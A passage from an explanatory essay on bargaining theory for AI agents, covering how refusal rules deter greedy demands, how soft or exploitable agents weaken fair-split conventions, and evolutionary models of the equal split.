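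Search will not be this easy everywhere. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes search on a platform, where software can look for the best partner with almost no effort, from search in an unstructured environment. It also raises the possibility that congestion could erase the gains from easier search when many agents search at once. Congestion could make each greedy attempt take more time and effort, but only after many bargainers had started searching. The first greedy searchers in a fair market would face no congestion, so it may limit how far greed spreads without stopping it from starting.

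Easy search also helps the people who face these demands. A buyer who refuses to pay $76 gives up a gain of $4, but if most sellers still ask $60, the buyer can expect to gain $19 from the next one. In general, a retaliator gains by refusing when $\delta/2$ is more than $1-x$, the share on offer. When $\delta$ is 0.95, this is true of every demand above 52.5%. Search therefore removes the sacrifice that refusing required in a single encounter, though it also removes most of the punishment that refusing inflicts.

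Soft agents can shop around too. Software that would accept $76 from the only seller it had found will pay $60 if it picks the cheaper of two quotes, because the second quote will nearly always be fair as long as greedy sellers are rare. A fair convention is therefore most at risk when demanders search for soft partners and those partners don't compare offers. The $e$ in the search threshold should count only the agents that accept greedy terms without comparing them. If a tenth of buyers used soft agents but nine in ten of those agents compared prices, the relevant share would be 1%, just under the 1.2% threshold for a 90% demand at a $\delta$ of 0.99.

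### Signs that a partner will give in

A demander who can't identify exploitable agents may still notice a sign associated with them, such as a particular brand of shopping software or an unusually quick reply. Suppose 5% of partners are exploitable, and 80% of exploitable agents show such a sign, compared with only 10% of retaliators. Among 1,000 partners, the numbers are as follows.

| | Show the sign | Don't show it | All |
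|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable agents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Retaliators | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Slope needed | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The sign is eight times as common among exploitable agents as among retaliators. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, $L$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a partner with the sign is exploitable are $L$ times the odds for a partner drawn at random. Since the slope needed to deter greed equals those odds, it rises by the same factor:

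$$s \ge L\,\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

In the example, the slope needed against demands aimed at partners with the sign rises from 0.05 to 0.42, even though fewer than a third of those partners are exploitable. The 95 retaliators who happen to look soft have to meet this higher requirement. If they know how they look, they can do so by refusing more often than everybody else. Otherwise, every retaliator has to refuse as though a demander might have taken them for soft.

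Suppose 5% of partners are exploitable and all the others refuse a 90% demand. In a single encounter, that demand still earns more on average than asking for half if the partner shows a sign of exploitability with a likelihood ratio above about 24. Two independent signs with a ratio of 5 each are enough, since ratios multiply. Weaker signs can be enough if the demander can also search. At a $\delta$ of 0.95, demanding 90% from everyone earns more than asking for half only if exploitable agents make up at least 5.9% of partners. That threshold falls to 0.8% if the demander asks for 90% only from partners with the sign in the table and asks everyone else for half.

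Past deals are especially informative. Suppose retaliators accept a 90% demand one time in nine, the rate that gives them a slope of 1, while exploitable agents always accept. A recorded acceptance is then nine times as likely from an exploitable agent as from a retaliator. If 5% of partners are exploitable to begin with, about 32% of those with one acceptance in one recorded encounter are exploitable, and 81% of those with two in two. At 81%, a 90% demand is worth making even if the remaining retaliators start refusing every time. Accepting now and then does a retaliator little harm unless records are kept, in which case a few unlucky acceptances make it look soft.

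Software may make such records easier to use. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* points out that agents can reduce the effort needed to extract and summarise information that people produce after a transaction, such as their experiences and feedback. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists a protocol, ERC-8004, for checking whether an agent is who it claims to be and has behaved well. Buyers and sellers have good reasons to want both, but a history that included the terms an agent had accepted would also show demanders which agents are likely to give in.

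### When demanders know exactly who is soft

With perfect recognition, the bicycle seller asks only exploitable agents for $76, so no retaliator can punish him. If 5 of his 100 buyers are exploitable, he gains $2,080 in total instead of $2,000. Every demand succeeds, so nothing is wasted.

The convention then splits into two norms. Firm bargainers go on dividing the pie equally and may never learn that others pay more, while each owner of an exploitable agent gains $4 instead of $20. Firm bargainers are safer under perfect recognition than with a moderately good sign of softness, because an imperfect sign leads demanders to try greedy prices on some of them by mistake. Perfect recognition is worse for the owners of soft agents, who are no longer protected by being hard to tell apart from everyone else.

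Whether both norms last depends on whether the losses drive soft agents out. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, studied a population in which they do. Players are equally likely to propose or respond, and more successful strategies spread. In the simplest version, a proposer offers either a high share $h$ or a low share $l$, and three strategies matter:

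- Selfish players offer the low share and accept anything.
- Soft players offer the high share but accept anything.
- Fair players offer the high share and refuse the low one.

When proposers know nothing about responders, soft and fair players earn the same among themselves, so their shares of the population drift. Selfish players can invade once the soft share exceeds $(1-h)/(1-l)$, where $h$ is the high offer and $l$ the low offer. For $h = 0.5$ and $l = 0.1$, this threshold is 5/9, the same ceiling as for a 90% demand under total refusal. Drift or repeated small invasions eventually push the soft share above the threshold, and selfish players take over.

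If proposers sometimes find out that a responder has a low threshold, high proposers offer soft responders $a$ less on average. In a mix of soft and fair players, everybody keeps the same amount when proposing, but a fair player gets $h$ when responding and a soft player gets only $h-a$. Soft players therefore become rarer even if $a$ is tiny, because the two types would otherwise earn the same.

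Selfish players can still win if they start out common enough, which in a contest with fair players alone means more than $1-h+a$ of the population, or 60% if $h$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.1. With random disturbances added, fair players win in the long run. When proposers have full information, even high proposers offer only the low share to anyone who will accept it, so selfish players lose their advantage over soft ones and the two earn the same among themselves. The fair strategy is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one where any player who switched would do worse.

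Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could set any offer and any minimum acceptable amount. Each played about 50 rounds in each role per generation, and those who earned more left more offspring, who inherited nearly the same strategy. A fraction $w$ of the population heard about each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, they tried a slightly lower offer to see whether the responder would accept less. Offers and minimums both fell close to zero when $w$ was zero, and both approached one half as $w$ rose.

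Such knowledge gives responders a reason to refuse low offers, because a responder who refuses one loses a little now but avoids low offers later. Suppose offers are either 0.5 or 0.1. A responder who refuses the low offer loses 0.1, but if accepting it would lead one future proposer to offer 0.1 instead of 0.5, the responder would lose 0.4 by accepting. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that such a proposer hears about it is more than one in four, even if the same two players never meet again.

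The simulated players settled on an equal split partly because Nowak and colleagues assumed that nobody insists on more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Without this assumption, they note, proposers with perfect knowledge end up offering almost everything, because a responder known to insist on 90% leaves them a choice between 10% and nothing. Information about responders shifts bargaining power towards them, but would not by itself stop the shift at an equal split.

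Related models differ on how much players need to know about their partners. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* reports that in a model by Kim and Lee, a dislike of inequality evolves when players know their partner's type, but that this result doesn't hold when they are uncertain of it. In an earlier model by Huck and Oechssler, players who punish low offers can persist even if others know only how common each type is.

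The main mechanism in Nowak and colleagues' model is missing where companies keep the behaviour of their deployed software constant. Proposers can still learn which agents are soft and offer them less, but those agents don't become firmer or rarer unless users leave or developers change the product. Copies of one product also share a reputation, since a proposer who has bargained with one copy can predict how the others will respond. The split between two norms could therefore last as long as the product sells.

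### Norms between visible groups

A tag can also come to mark soft partners even if it had no connection with softness at first. O'Connor describes models in which two groups, say greens and yellows, differ only in colour. Their members play the demand game, can treat the two colours differently, and copy successful strategies from their own group. Each group can settle on the equal split internally, while three arrangements are stable between the groups: both demand half, yellows demand 70% and greens 30%, or the reverse.

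Once all yellows demand 70%, a green who asks them for half gets nothing. Asking for half earns a green more than accepting 30% only if over 60% of yellows have lowered their demands to half. A green can be firm with other greens and still accept 30% from every yellow, so the tag now perfectly shows that a green will be soft with yellows, even though it revealed nothing at the start. In a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, where nobody starts with more power than anyone else, two groups most often reach the equal split, O'Connor reports, but they also regularly reach the unfair arrangements.

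A group can end up at a disadvantage simply because it is small. O'Connor describes work by Justin Bruner in which members of a small group meet outsiders more often than members of the large group do, and so adapt to them faster. In many cases the small group settles on safe, modest demands, and the large group then learns to take advantage of this. The effect can reverse when high demands do better on average during the learning period, because the small group is then the first to make them.

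These norms depend on tags that people can read but can't change. O'Connor reports that in models by Popa and colleagues, the unfair arrangement is impossible when members of the disadvantaged group can adopt the other tag, and less likely when tags are more ambiguous. Buyers could similarly avoid the unfair arrangement if their software could pass for an ordinary customer.

### Can a few soft members weaken a whole group?

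In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) asked whether a few unusual members could determine how others treat their entire group. In their model, two groups of equal size play the demand game for a pie of 10, and in the results they show, players can demand 4, 5 or 6. Each player remembers a fixed number of demands that members of the other group have made to them, and chooses the demand that would have done best against those. Nearly everyone gets nothing when bargaining fails, but a few members of one group have a better fallback, which represents power in the model.

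Searching is one source of such a fallback. If a bargainer can get half of a pie of 10 from the next partner and $\delta$ is 0.8, their fallback is 4, which is within the range that LaCroix and O'Connor tested.

In a population of ten, a single powerful member made their whole group more likely to end up demanding 6 from the other group and less likely to settle for 4. The powerful member can risk making high demands, and partners who have learned to give way to that person then give way to others in the same group. One powerful member had less influence in larger populations, but four in a population of 40 had even more influence than one in a population of ten.

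The advantage persisted when players kept a separate memory of each partner, as long as they drew on their experience of the group when meeting someone new, but it disappeared when everyone had one fixed partner from the start. When players mixed at random for 100 rounds before pairing off, and powerful members had a fallback of 4.5, 90% of powerful members ended up demanding 6, as did 31% of the ordinary members of their group. That 31% was about twice the share seen without any difference in power. When both sides had equal numbers of powerful members, the group whose powerful members were more visible, because they interacted twice as often, gained the advantage.

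LaCroix and O'Connor only made some members stronger, so their results don't show whether a few weak members can disadvantage their whole group. The mechanism looks reversible, since partners could equally well generalise from soft members. But in the demand game, it takes far fewer tough members than soft ones to change how outsiders treat a group. If more than 20% of a group demand 60% and the rest demand half, outsiders do better by demanding 40%, which is compatible with both demands, than by demanding half. If some members instead settle for 40% and the rest demand half, outsiders do better by demanding 60% only when these soft members make up more than five sixths of the group.

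The difference between the two thresholds shrinks when the available demands are further apart. With demands of 20%, 50% and 80%, the thresholds are 60% and 62.5%. The difference also depends on the other members refusing every greedy demand outright, which the rules of the demand game require.

The closest existing model of weakness spreading through a group comes from Gallo (2011), in *Bargaining and social structure*. Buyers and sellers play the demand game, and before each round they hear about a sample of the other side's past demands through contacts in their own group. They choose the best reply to that sample, apart from rare mistakes. In the long run everyone in a group gets the same share, and that share depends on the group's least-informed members. If $z_b$ and $z_s$ are the sample sizes of the least-informed buyer and seller, and neither side minds risk, buyers get

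$$\frac{z_b}{z_b+z_s}.$$

Suppose everybody hears about ten past demands except one buyer, who hears about five. All the buyers then end up with a third of the pie instead of half. A few mistakenly high demands make up a large part of a small sample, so the poorly informed buyer concedes first. Other buyers' partners come to expect the concession, and over time the lower share becomes the convention for the whole group.

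Gallo compared the model with prices at New York's Fulton fish market, where Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. Gallo attributes the gap to denser ties among Asian buyers, which would let them share price information faster. This explanation is supported by the fact that the gap appeared only after a few hours of trading, and that prices varied less and less among Asian buyers but not among white buyers. Gallo (2020) later ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Communication Networks in Markets*, that assigned people to four networks. People did better in networks that were dense or where everyone had a similar number of contacts, and their results didn't depend on their own position in the network. Both findings fit the model, though the fish market data can't show whether the least-informed buyers were responsible for the price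 gap.

Gallo's weak members want a better deal but lack information, whereas an exploitable agent may know the going rate and accept less anyway. None of these models puts a few such agents into a visible group of otherwise firm bargainers, but the likelihood ratio gives a reason to expect some spillover. If 30% of shopping agents are soft, and sellers can recognise a shopping agent but not which kind it is, the firm ones have to impose a slope of 0.43 to deter greedy demands on all of them. They can do this in a single encounter by refusing. But if sellers can move to another partner at a $\delta$ of 0.95, the slope is only 0.0625 even when every firm agent refuses a 90% demand, so sellers profit from making that demand of every shopping agent, firm or soft.

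## How to choose a refusal rule when people honestly disagree about fairness

A bicycle seller can ask for more than half of the gain without being greedy. He might, for example, have spent an afternoon fixing the brakes and think the buyer should pay for his time. A buyer who refuses high prices to deter greedy sellers will sometimes refuse him too, and both then lose a deal they wanted. Steeper retaliation makes a convention harder to upset, but it also prevents more of these deals.

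### What a disagreement costs

Suppose two people are splitting a pie of 12, and the responder thinks 6:6 is fair. The proposer sincerely believes 7 is their own fair share and offers 5. Under the 6/7 rule, the responder refuses about one time in seven, and both lose the whole pie when that happens, so the average loss is 12/7, or about 1.7. If the responder sets the rule to withstand a population in which 25% of agents are exploitable, the average loss is 2.3. If the responder always refuses such offers, it is 12.

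The highest safe acceptance rate from the slope condition gives a general formula. For a pie of 1, a retaliator has to refuse a demand of $x$ with probability of at least

$$1-p(x) = \frac{x-\tfrac12}{(1-e)\,x}.$$

The exploitable share $e$ appears only in the factor $1/(1-e)$, so guarding against exploitable agents raises the refusal rate for every demand by the same proportion.

| Exploitable share the rule withstands | Responder refuses 7:5 | Average loss out of 12 |
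|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 19% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 29% | 3.4 |
| 86% (total refusal) | 100% | 12 |

Agents lose only 0.2 more per disagreement under a refusal rule that withstands a 10% share of exploitable agents than under one that withstands none. They lose another 8.6 per disagreement if they move from a rule that withstands a 50% share to total refusal.

The same two people also lose deals when they swap roles. The one who believes in 6:6 now offers 6, but the other thinks a proposer in that position deserves only 5 and accepts with probability 5/6. The average loss is 2.

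### A cut-off, a slope or no penalty

Total refusal is a sharp cut-off, so agents lose as much over a small disagreement as over a large one. *Ultimatum Game* points out that two agents would end up with nothing if one thought the fair share of $10 was $5 and the other thought it was $4.99. Under a gradual rule, that one-cent disagreement would cost them about two cents on average. But a cut-off deters greed even when most partners are exploitable, and a demander notices it after a few bargains. It also costs nothing if everybody agrees on what is fair, because nobody has to refuse.

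A gradual refusal rule can still be wasteful. A reader of Samin's *How to Give in to Threats* (2024) suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that a responder accepts 40% of the pie 40% of the time. Proposers then do best by offering half, but the responder refuses half of those fair offers. A proposer who asks for 7 out of 12 averages 2.92 instead of 3, a loss of only 0.08. The rule therefore wastes far more than the 6/7 rule, yet asking for 7 still becomes better than asking for half once about 8% of partners accept everything.

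Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the third option in the discussion under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. It is the rule mentioned earlier, which gives each side what the other thinks it is due. In the example, the side claiming 7 gets 6 and the side claiming 6 gets 5, so together they lose 1 because they disagree.

*Ultimatum Game* reports that Armstrong also proved that no bargaining solution can always use the whole pie and give people no reason to lie about their preferences. Some waste is therefore unavoidable, but Armstrong's rule keeps it small. Another participant said that if both sides use the same method and honestly disagree, the version without a penalty is better for both.

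The main objection is that a bargainer who loses nothing by claiming too much may do so for no reason. One participant imagined "pirates", agents who choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is unaffected. Against Armstrong's rule, a pirate can claim the whole pie, still receive 6 and leave the other side with nothing. Even the smallest penalty for claiming too much is enough to stop pirates.

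Stopping bargainers who hope to meet an exploitable partner takes a stronger penalty, one that satisfies the slope condition. Armstrong's rule has a slope of zero, so even one such partner in 100 makes greed worthwhile.

Yudkowsky's descending lists can add such a penalty to Armstrong's rule. For every unit a side gives up, its list lowers the other side's payoff by a fraction $e$ of a unit. When $e$ is 25%, the lists in the example meet where the side claiming 7 gets 5.67 and the other gets 4.67. The claimant loses a third of a unit by claiming one unit too much, which is exactly the slope needed. If $e$ is zero, the lists meet at Armstrong's outcome.

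| Rule | Side claiming 7 gets | Side claiming 6 gets | Loss | Greed pays once $e$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's rule | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| 6/7 rule | 6 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0% |
| Descending lists, set for 25% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 25% |
| Random refusal, set for 25% | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 25% |
| Sharp cut-off | 0 | 0 | 12 | 86% |

The descending lists can withstand 25% of agents being exploitable, and they lose about as much as the 6/7 rule, which can't withstand any. They work only if the two sides can make a smaller deal, for instance by trading a smaller quantity. A buyer and a seller can't trade five sixths of a bicycle, so they have to rely on occasional refusals.

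A reluctant partner might also reject the whole procedure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the example of an AI that expects its counterpart to back down in a real conflict. If this AI agreed to the lists, the counterpart would know that holding out had become less dangerous and might claim more. The counterpart could promise not to claim more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the AI had opted out, which is hard.

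### AI agents with different fairness norms

Most real bargains are less symmetrical than a plain division of money. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games in which several outcomes could reasonably be called fair. In the simplest one, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. Tossing a coin between the two outcomes maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, which is a third common standard. Companies that train their negotiating software separately could each choose a different standard in good faith.

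In a second game, a red and a blue agent moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins required both agents to step on them together. Collecting these gave the highest total but favoured one agent. The other agent could collect some coins alone. A norm that values equality as well as a high total would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes do this without retaliation.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Some agents learned while anticipating how their behaviour would change what the other learned. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a chosen norm and punishing a partner who departed from it. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the games with competing norms, they did slightly worse when they shared a norm and much worse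 when they didn't.

In the coin game, a score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the norms, and 0 means complete failure. Two tit-for-tat agents that both aimed for the highest total scored 0.82. When one of them met an agent that also disliked inequality, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, the same two norms scored 0.92, probably because each agent then followed the norm that favoured its partner. Disagreement lowered the score only when both sides wanted more than the other would concede. Some of the damage also came from tit-for-tat agents mistaking a partner's fairness norm for cheating and punishing it.

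Stastny and colleagues then gave the agents a set of acceptable norms. Each agent first checks whether its partner is following a different norm from the set. If so, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the norms. The score was 0.69 when one of these flexible agents met an agent aiming for the highest total, and 0.91 when two flexible agents met.

But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one always ends up following the stubborn agent's norm. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, a flexible player who prefers Bach gets 2 instead of 4 against a partner who will only play Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues show that this tradeoff is unavoidable. If two agents follow different norms, and each norm is an equilibrium when both sides follow it, neither agent can get more than the other's norm would give it. Otherwise it would gain by breaking that norm,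 and the norm would not be an equilibrium. With the pie of 12, the side claiming 7 can get at most 6 and the other side at most 5, which is exactly what Armstrong's rule gives them. Agents that waste less than this must be exploitable.

The set of norms a flexible agent accepts limits how far others can exploit it. Stastny and colleagues count a norm as reasonable only if it is impartial, meaning that swapping the two players would not change how it is applied. In a game with possible outcomes of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial norm favours the second, so a flexible agent can treat a demand for it as greed. However, their agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of norms written in advance. A buyer who can't see the seller's costs has a harder time telling whether the seller sincerely holds a fairness norm or is using it as an excuse to demand more.

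More recent experiments suggest that language models avoid many disputes by giving in. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions based on fairness norms, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Statistical agents built to maximise their gains often refused. Total gains could still be similar, so we can't tell from a market's overall efficiency whether its members would resist an unfair demand.

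Agreement doesn't guarantee a good deal, either. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks. Claude captured nearly all of the available gain most often, in 21.2% of cases compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4, but many of Claude's deals were lopsided. Each model reached deals that were both efficient and fair in only 8% to 9% of cases, even though a split as uneven as 72:28 counted as fair. These were all completed deals, so refusals don't explain the lost gains.

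### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

In his original proposal, Yudkowsky says that a rational agent shouldn't give in to blackmail. But a responder who announces that they will refuse 7:5 is trying to get a better offer by warning of an action that hurts both sides. One of Samin's readers suggests that a warning is a threat only if carrying it out leaves the person who gave it worse off than if they had never given it. By this test, a bank that warns it will repossess a house after missed mortgage payments is not making a threat, because repossession is in its interest anyway. But a responder who turns down 5 out of 12 loses 5, so their warning looks like a threat. A proposer who sincerely believes 7:5 is fair will also see little difference between this responder and one who insists on 9.

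The best reply is that a refusal leaves the proposer no worse off than if the two had never met, whereas extortion makes the victim worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that giving in to extortion encourages more of it, while successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to harm you. Under the 6/7 rule, the proposer also loses only a little more than they would gain by asking for too much.

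The proposer can use the same rule against a responder who demands too much. If a responder rejects any offer below $9 out of $10, *Ultimatum Game* suggests offering $9 at most 55% of the time, which leaves the responder with slightly less than $5 on average. Samin applies this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose the fair payoff is 2, and a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way and -100 if they crash. If the other driver gives way 97% of the time, the aggressive driver averages 1.85, which is less than the fair payoff. Refusing 3% of the time is enough because a crash is so bad for the aggressive driver.

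Both sides of this dispute need to know the fair split to decide whether the responder is resisting a greedy demand or making one, but the players disagree about what that split is. Another of Samin's readers argues that the person making a threat and the person receiving it face the same choice, since each would like to commit to a position and make the other adapt. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, warns against settling such questions with words like "exploit" and "punish", and asks instead what each side expects its commitments to achieve. For a fair convention, that means checking whether greedy demands do better on average than fair ones, and the calculation is the same whether or not we call a refusal a threat.

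### Should repeated refusals change your idea of fairness?

If half of your partners reject what you consider fair, you may have misjudged how much they give up in the deal. One of Samin's readers argues that never changing your mind could be almost as wasteful as never giving in, because real agreements involve many terms. For example, if a contract has five terms and the responder independently refuses each with a probability of one in seven, all five terms are accepted only 46% of the time. In the novel that introduced the 6/7 rule, children play the game repeatedly to converge on a shared idea of fairness and refuse less often.

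Someone who learns to accept 5 out of 12 because others keep demanding 7 has become an exploitable agent. Suppose 5% of a population is exploitable at first, and a fifth of the retaliators then soften in this way. The exploitable share rises to 24%, and the slope needed from everyone else rises from 0.05 to 0.32. In DiGiovanni's example of the incentive this creates, Bob's software lowers its demands whenever they conflict with Alice's, so Alice has a reason to write software that demands more from programs like Bob's. Samin therefore accepts revision among people who are still learning how much effort things take for one another, but advises against it with strangers who have very different ideas of fairness, and especially against moving towards an asymmetric split.

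Even reconsidering a single refusal can be risky. One of Samin's readers points out that if the responder is always willing to reconsider, a proposer can ask for 9 out of 10, succeed about half the time and otherwise settle for 5, averaging 7. But a seller may also have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as discovering that other buyers pay less than expected. Samin suggests refusing all opening offers, explaining the rule, and applying the random refusal only to the final offer, though the responder still has to know which offer is final.

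It is safer to revise your view of what is fair in response to evidence than in response to repeated refusals, because a refusal alone is not a reason to pay more. A receipt for new brake parts is such a reason, and a seller who believes that new parts justify a higher price should also accept this when buying.

Programs that can read each other's code have another option. DiGiovanni describes "renegotiation programs", which change their response only if the partner's demands are the same as they would have been against the original, unyielding program, so a partner can't gain by demanding more in the expectation of flexibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from 2024, also looks for ways to limit the losses when demands are incompatible, partly because AI systems with strong general abilities may still bargain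 poorly.

### Setting the rule

Choosing a refusal rule starts with estimating the exploitable share, $e$. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen partners in a trial accept any offer, the best estimate of $e$ is 10%, but with a sample this small, anything from about 5% to 18% is plausible. If demanders can search for exploitable partners or recognise them, they lose less from refusals, and the rule has to be harsher than one calculated for a single encounter.

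The next step is to estimate how often partners sincerely ask for more than half, and how much more. One test of sincerity is whether they apply the same principle when it works against them. Suppose that 20% of partners honestly ask for 7 out of 12. If you accepted 7 from everyone and refused only larger demands, greedy bargainers would ask for 7 too, and it would become the usual demand.

Finally, the slope should be just above the minimum for the highest plausible value of $e$. If that value is 18%, responders should accept 7:5 slightly less than 83% of the time, compared with 84% for the best estimate of 10%. This safety margin reduces payoffs by about 0.04 per encounter, or 0.3% of the pie. Underestimating $e$ is more dangerous. If responders plan for 5% and the true share is 18%, asking for 7 earns 6.14 on average, and greedy demands start to spread.

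Most of the remaining loss comes from honest disagreement. When the rule is set for 18%, the loss is 0.42 per encounter, and 0.34 of that would remain even if nobody were exploitable. Halving the number of honest disagreements would reduce the loss about five times as much as removing the safety margin would.

Some disagreements arise because the responder misreads the claim. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), one player claims part of a resource, and the other observes that claim imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when claims are harder to observe. If the players meet repeatedly, they can deter aggressive claims and avoid conflict when the claimant also sees what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. A buyer who refuses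 a price should therefore tell the seller what share of the gain the price appears to take, so that an honest seller can correct the estimate.

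## What happens when bargainers copy whoever earns most

The slope condition treats the share of exploitable agents as fixed. When people copy successful strategies, that share can rise while every deal still looks fair, until greedy demands, which used to earn less than fair ones, start to earn more.

### Obstinate and responsive bargainers

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a version of the demand game in which bargainers can recognise each other's strategies before they play. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everybody. Responsive agents, which Ellingsen calls "sophisticated", ask for whatever their partner's demand leaves over, so they ask for 10% when the partner demands 90% and for 80% when the partner demands 20%. Recognition therefore lets them give way to a high demand even in the demand game.

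In the version set out in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004), two responsive agents split the pie equally. The table shows what the row player earns in three kinds of encounter.

| | Partner always demands 0.5 | Partner is responsive | Partner always demands 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Responsive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always demand 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

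Responsive agents break up the unequal mixes in which a population with fixed demands can get stuck. In Skyrms's mix, where everyone averages 0.4, a responsive newcomer takes 60% from the modest two thirds and 40% from the greedy third. It averages 0.53, so it spreads and the mix breaks down. Ellingsen found that when the size of the pie is certain, an equal split is the only stable outcome. The stable populations are those in which more than half of the agents obstinately demand exactly half and the rest are responsive.

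The threshold is one half because a greedy newcomer can earn more than everyone else only if more than half of the population is responsive. Fair obstinate agents give it nothing and responsive agents give it whatever it demands, so a newcomer who demands $x$ earns $x$ times the fraction of agents who are responsive. It earns most by demanding the whole pie, which gives it a payoff equal to that fraction, while everyone else earns 0.5. This is the ceiling of $1/(2x)$ from the slope calculation, with $x$ equal to 1.

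These states are stable only in a weak sense. For games with two strategies, *Understanding Norm Change* (2017) calls an equilibrium stable if the replicator dynamics always return the population to it after a tiny share of agents change strategy. Ellingsen's states would not meet that definition, because fair and responsive agents earn the same among themselves, like the strict and soft responders in the ultimatum game. The population can therefore drift unnoticed from 90% fair to 51% fair.

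The slide also favors responsive agents. As the table shows, a responsive agent never earns less than a fair one, and it earns more against partners who demand 90% or who ask for too little. The two do equally badly only against someone who demands everything. Greedy agents can therefore weaken the convention even if they die out. Suppose 50% of the population is fair, 40% is responsive and 10% demands 90%. Under the replicator dynamics the greedy agents die out, but by then responsive agents make up about 47% of the population, up from 44% of the non-greedy agents at the start.

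### When the size of the pie is uncertain

Ellingsen's result changes if the environment is noisy enough. Responsive and greedy agents can then persist together, and some encounters end in conflict. Ellingsen (1995) explains, in a working paper also called *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, that flexible behaviour tends to appear in noisy environments and that it attracts greed.

An example with its own assumptions shows how obstinate and responsive agents can support each other. Suppose the pie is either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. Obstinate agents commit to a fixed demand before they know the pie's size, while responsive agents see the size first. If everybody demands 0.4, every deal succeeds, but a third of each large pie is unclaimed. A responsive newcomer takes 0.4 from a small pie and 0.8 from a large one. It averages 0.6 while the others earn 0.4, so they copy it and its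 strategy spreads.

Once responsive agents are common, greedy agents do well by demanding 0.8 from them. The responsive agent then gets nothing from a small pie and 0.4 from a large one, which averages 0.2. Two greedy agents who meet both demand 0.8 and get nothing. The population settles at 60% greedy and 40% responsive, where each type earns 0.32, and 36% of encounters are between two greedy agents and end without a deal.

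If the pie were always 1, this arrangement would not last. An agent demanding 95% would earn more from responsive partners than one demanding 90%, and demands would climb until they reached the whole pie. Responsive agents would then get nothing from greedy ones and would die out. In the example, however, a demand above 0.8 fails whenever the pie is small. A demand of 1.2 succeeds only half the time and averages 0.6, so greedy agents do best by demanding 0.8, which leaves their partners some payoff.

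In Ellingsen's model, small disturbances to the size of the pie seem to help fairness, and large ones to hurt it. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, summarises the model as showing that only fair agents remain with some perturbation of the pie. The example is less favourable to fair agents, because a fixed sum can never suit two sizes of pie, however close they are. Wasteful demands can also persist for reasons other than uncertainty. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough bargaining survives in a two-stage version of the demand game and can waste almost all of the gain.

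### A convention that breaks down and returns

Dawid and Dermietzel asked what happens to the equal split if random changes of strategy never stop. They simulated 100 agents for 50,000 periods. In each period the agents paired off at random and bargained once. An agent could demand any of 11 shares, from nothing to the whole pie in steps of a tenth, or be responsive. If two demands added up to no more than the whole pie, the agents split all of it in proportion to their demands.

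Agents occasionally copied the strategy of an agent who had earned well. Each time, there was a 1% chance that the agent instead got a strategy drawn at random from all 12. In the runs described first, all agents copied at once every 50 periods, for 1,000 rounds of copying with about one random change per round.

Dawid and Dermietzel first left out the responsive strategy. Under both weak and strong selection, almost everyone was soon demanding half, and the population stayed there apart from small deviations caused by the random changes.

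After the responsive strategy was added, the equal split still emerged but repeatedly broke down. In the run described in most detail, an agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its average earnings. For long stretches until nearly period 20,000, almost every agent always demanded half. Then a few random changes produced responsive agents. For a short time, some agents also always demanded 20%, which helped the responsive agents, who got 80% from them while fair agents got 71%. The rest of the responsive agents' spread was due to chance.

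The usual bargain stayed the same for about another 3,000 periods. Responsive agents were now a large part of the population, but they split equally with each other and with fair agents. Around period 23,000, random changes produced a small group who demanded the whole pie. If 60% of the population had been responsive, for instance, these agents would have earned 0.6 on average against 0.5 for everyone else. Their numbers would have grown by a fifth with each round of copying and doubled in under 200 periods.

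Greedy agents spread quickly and wiped out both the fair and the responsive agents. With no responsive partners left to agree with them, nearly every encounter failed and average earnings fell close to zero.

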